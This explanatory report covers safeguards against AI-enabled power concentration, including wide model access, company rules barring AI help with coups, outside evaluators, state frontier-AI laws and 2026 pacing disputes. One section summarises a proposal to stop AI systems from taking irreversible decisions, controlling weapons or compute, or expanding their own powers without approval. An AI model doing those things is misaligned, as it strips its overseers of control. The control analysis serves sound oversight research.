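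An expiry date can remove good rules as well as bad ones. For example, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. A temporary rule can also become permanent, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995, when its members extended its original 25-year term indefinitely. And an expiry date works only if others can still enforce it. They couldn't if a temporary AGI project became stronger than all its member governments.

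Space is the hardest case. MacAskill suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources there, perhaps starting once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, because he fears that whoever arrives first will otherwise keep everything. Goldstein and Salib reply that trade would eventually move the resources to those who could use them best, much as Rockefeller's early lead in oil didn't last. But a court broke up Rockefeller's company, which it could do only because the government was stronger than he was.

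### Wide access to strong models

80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted groups, so that no small group gains a decisive advantage. Forethought suggests the same in its work on coups.

Much of this already happens without any law, because companies sell access to strong models and anyone can download others. But the leading companies keep their most powerful systems to themselves. Official access also favours governments over their critics. According to Lawfare, a US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government use top models up to 30 days before their release.

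Wide access also spreads dangerous abilities, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so the model's general improvement had a much larger effect than removing the material. Limiting access to trusted groups is safer, but leaders could then fill those groups with allies.

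### Rules against helping with power grabs

MacAskill and 80,000 Hours both want AI systems to follow the law, and MacAskill also wants them to refuse to help with coups. Some companies have written related rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) includes human agency among the values its models should follow, within boundaries OpenAI sets.

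These documents leave the companies in charge. Anthropic can tell Claude to refuse Anthropic's own requests, but it can also rewrite the constitution or train another model without it. A public commitment makes either change easier to notice, and employees may object, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to prevent the change.

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose limiting what AI systems can do, whatever their values. No system could take an irreversible decision by itself, directly control critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, or expand its own powers without outside approval. One reason is that small risks add up. If a system takes a million actions a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of such harm within a year is about 31 per cent.

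Shu and Wei present a theorem that these limits keep humans in control, but it follows almost directly from their definitions, since the limits already reserve the decisive powers for humans. The theorem also leaves open which humans are in control, so one president who approved every irreversible decision would satisfy all three limits. Shu and Wei expect competition to weaken the limits, because human review is slow and expensive.

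### Outside evaluators

People outside a company can enforce rules on it only if they know what it is doing. 80,000 Hours recommends audits, more transparency and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Three American states have passed laws of this kind, but only California's was in force in December 2026. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

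| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

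Companies have also invited evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October the company gave six people from the nonprofit METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

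Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to anger it, and so may employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, an evaluator with a legal right of access would depend less on good relations with the company. But that right would also give more influence to the government that appoints or licenses evaluators, and 80,000 Hours warns that stronger oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

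### Limits on the pace of development

Slower progress would give people more time to use the other safeguards. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that US and Chinese leaders would both probably want to slow an intelligence explosion, because those already in power have the most to lose from upheaval. But either country might race ahead while the other waits.

Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI slowly. Each gains 3 points a year if both go slowly and 1 if both race. A country that races while the other goes slowly gains 5 that year, but both race from then on. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if the chance that the contest will continue each year is more than 50 per cent. But if one secret sprint could win a permanent advantage, the other country might have no chance to punish it. An agreement to slow down therefore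 depends on spotting breaches early, which MacAskill thinks is easier for chip factories and power stations than for software.

He also suggests that the United States could build up a large lead and then use it to slow down safely, or that several countries could build AGI together. Both plans could produce the single dominant power they are meant to avoid, so he wants power divided among several companies or among the members of a coalition. A promise to share the benefits could also help, because 80 per cent of an enormous fortune is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it.

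#### The 2026 dispute over pacing laws

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

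Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Safety advocates had criticised Anthropic for almost the opposite reason. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

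Whether pacing laws would entrench the leading companies depends on how the laws are written. If following the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 per cent. Exempting smaller developers, as New York does, reduces this problem. A compulsory wait could instead narrow the leaders' advantage if it applied only to them. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed model on sale, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could remove most of that gap. Applying the same wait to every developer would preserve the current order.

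The choice of what to measure could also favour some companies. At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says they suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. No limit of either kind was law in early December.

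Hanson's objection applies most directly to the power to block training. A government that can stop any company from building a stronger model can also stop every company except the one it favours, or exempt its own project. Amodei's plan depends on such a power, because anyone who waited voluntarily would fall behind those who didn't. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by applying the same limits to government projects, letting courts review each decision and making the power expire unless the legislature renewed it.
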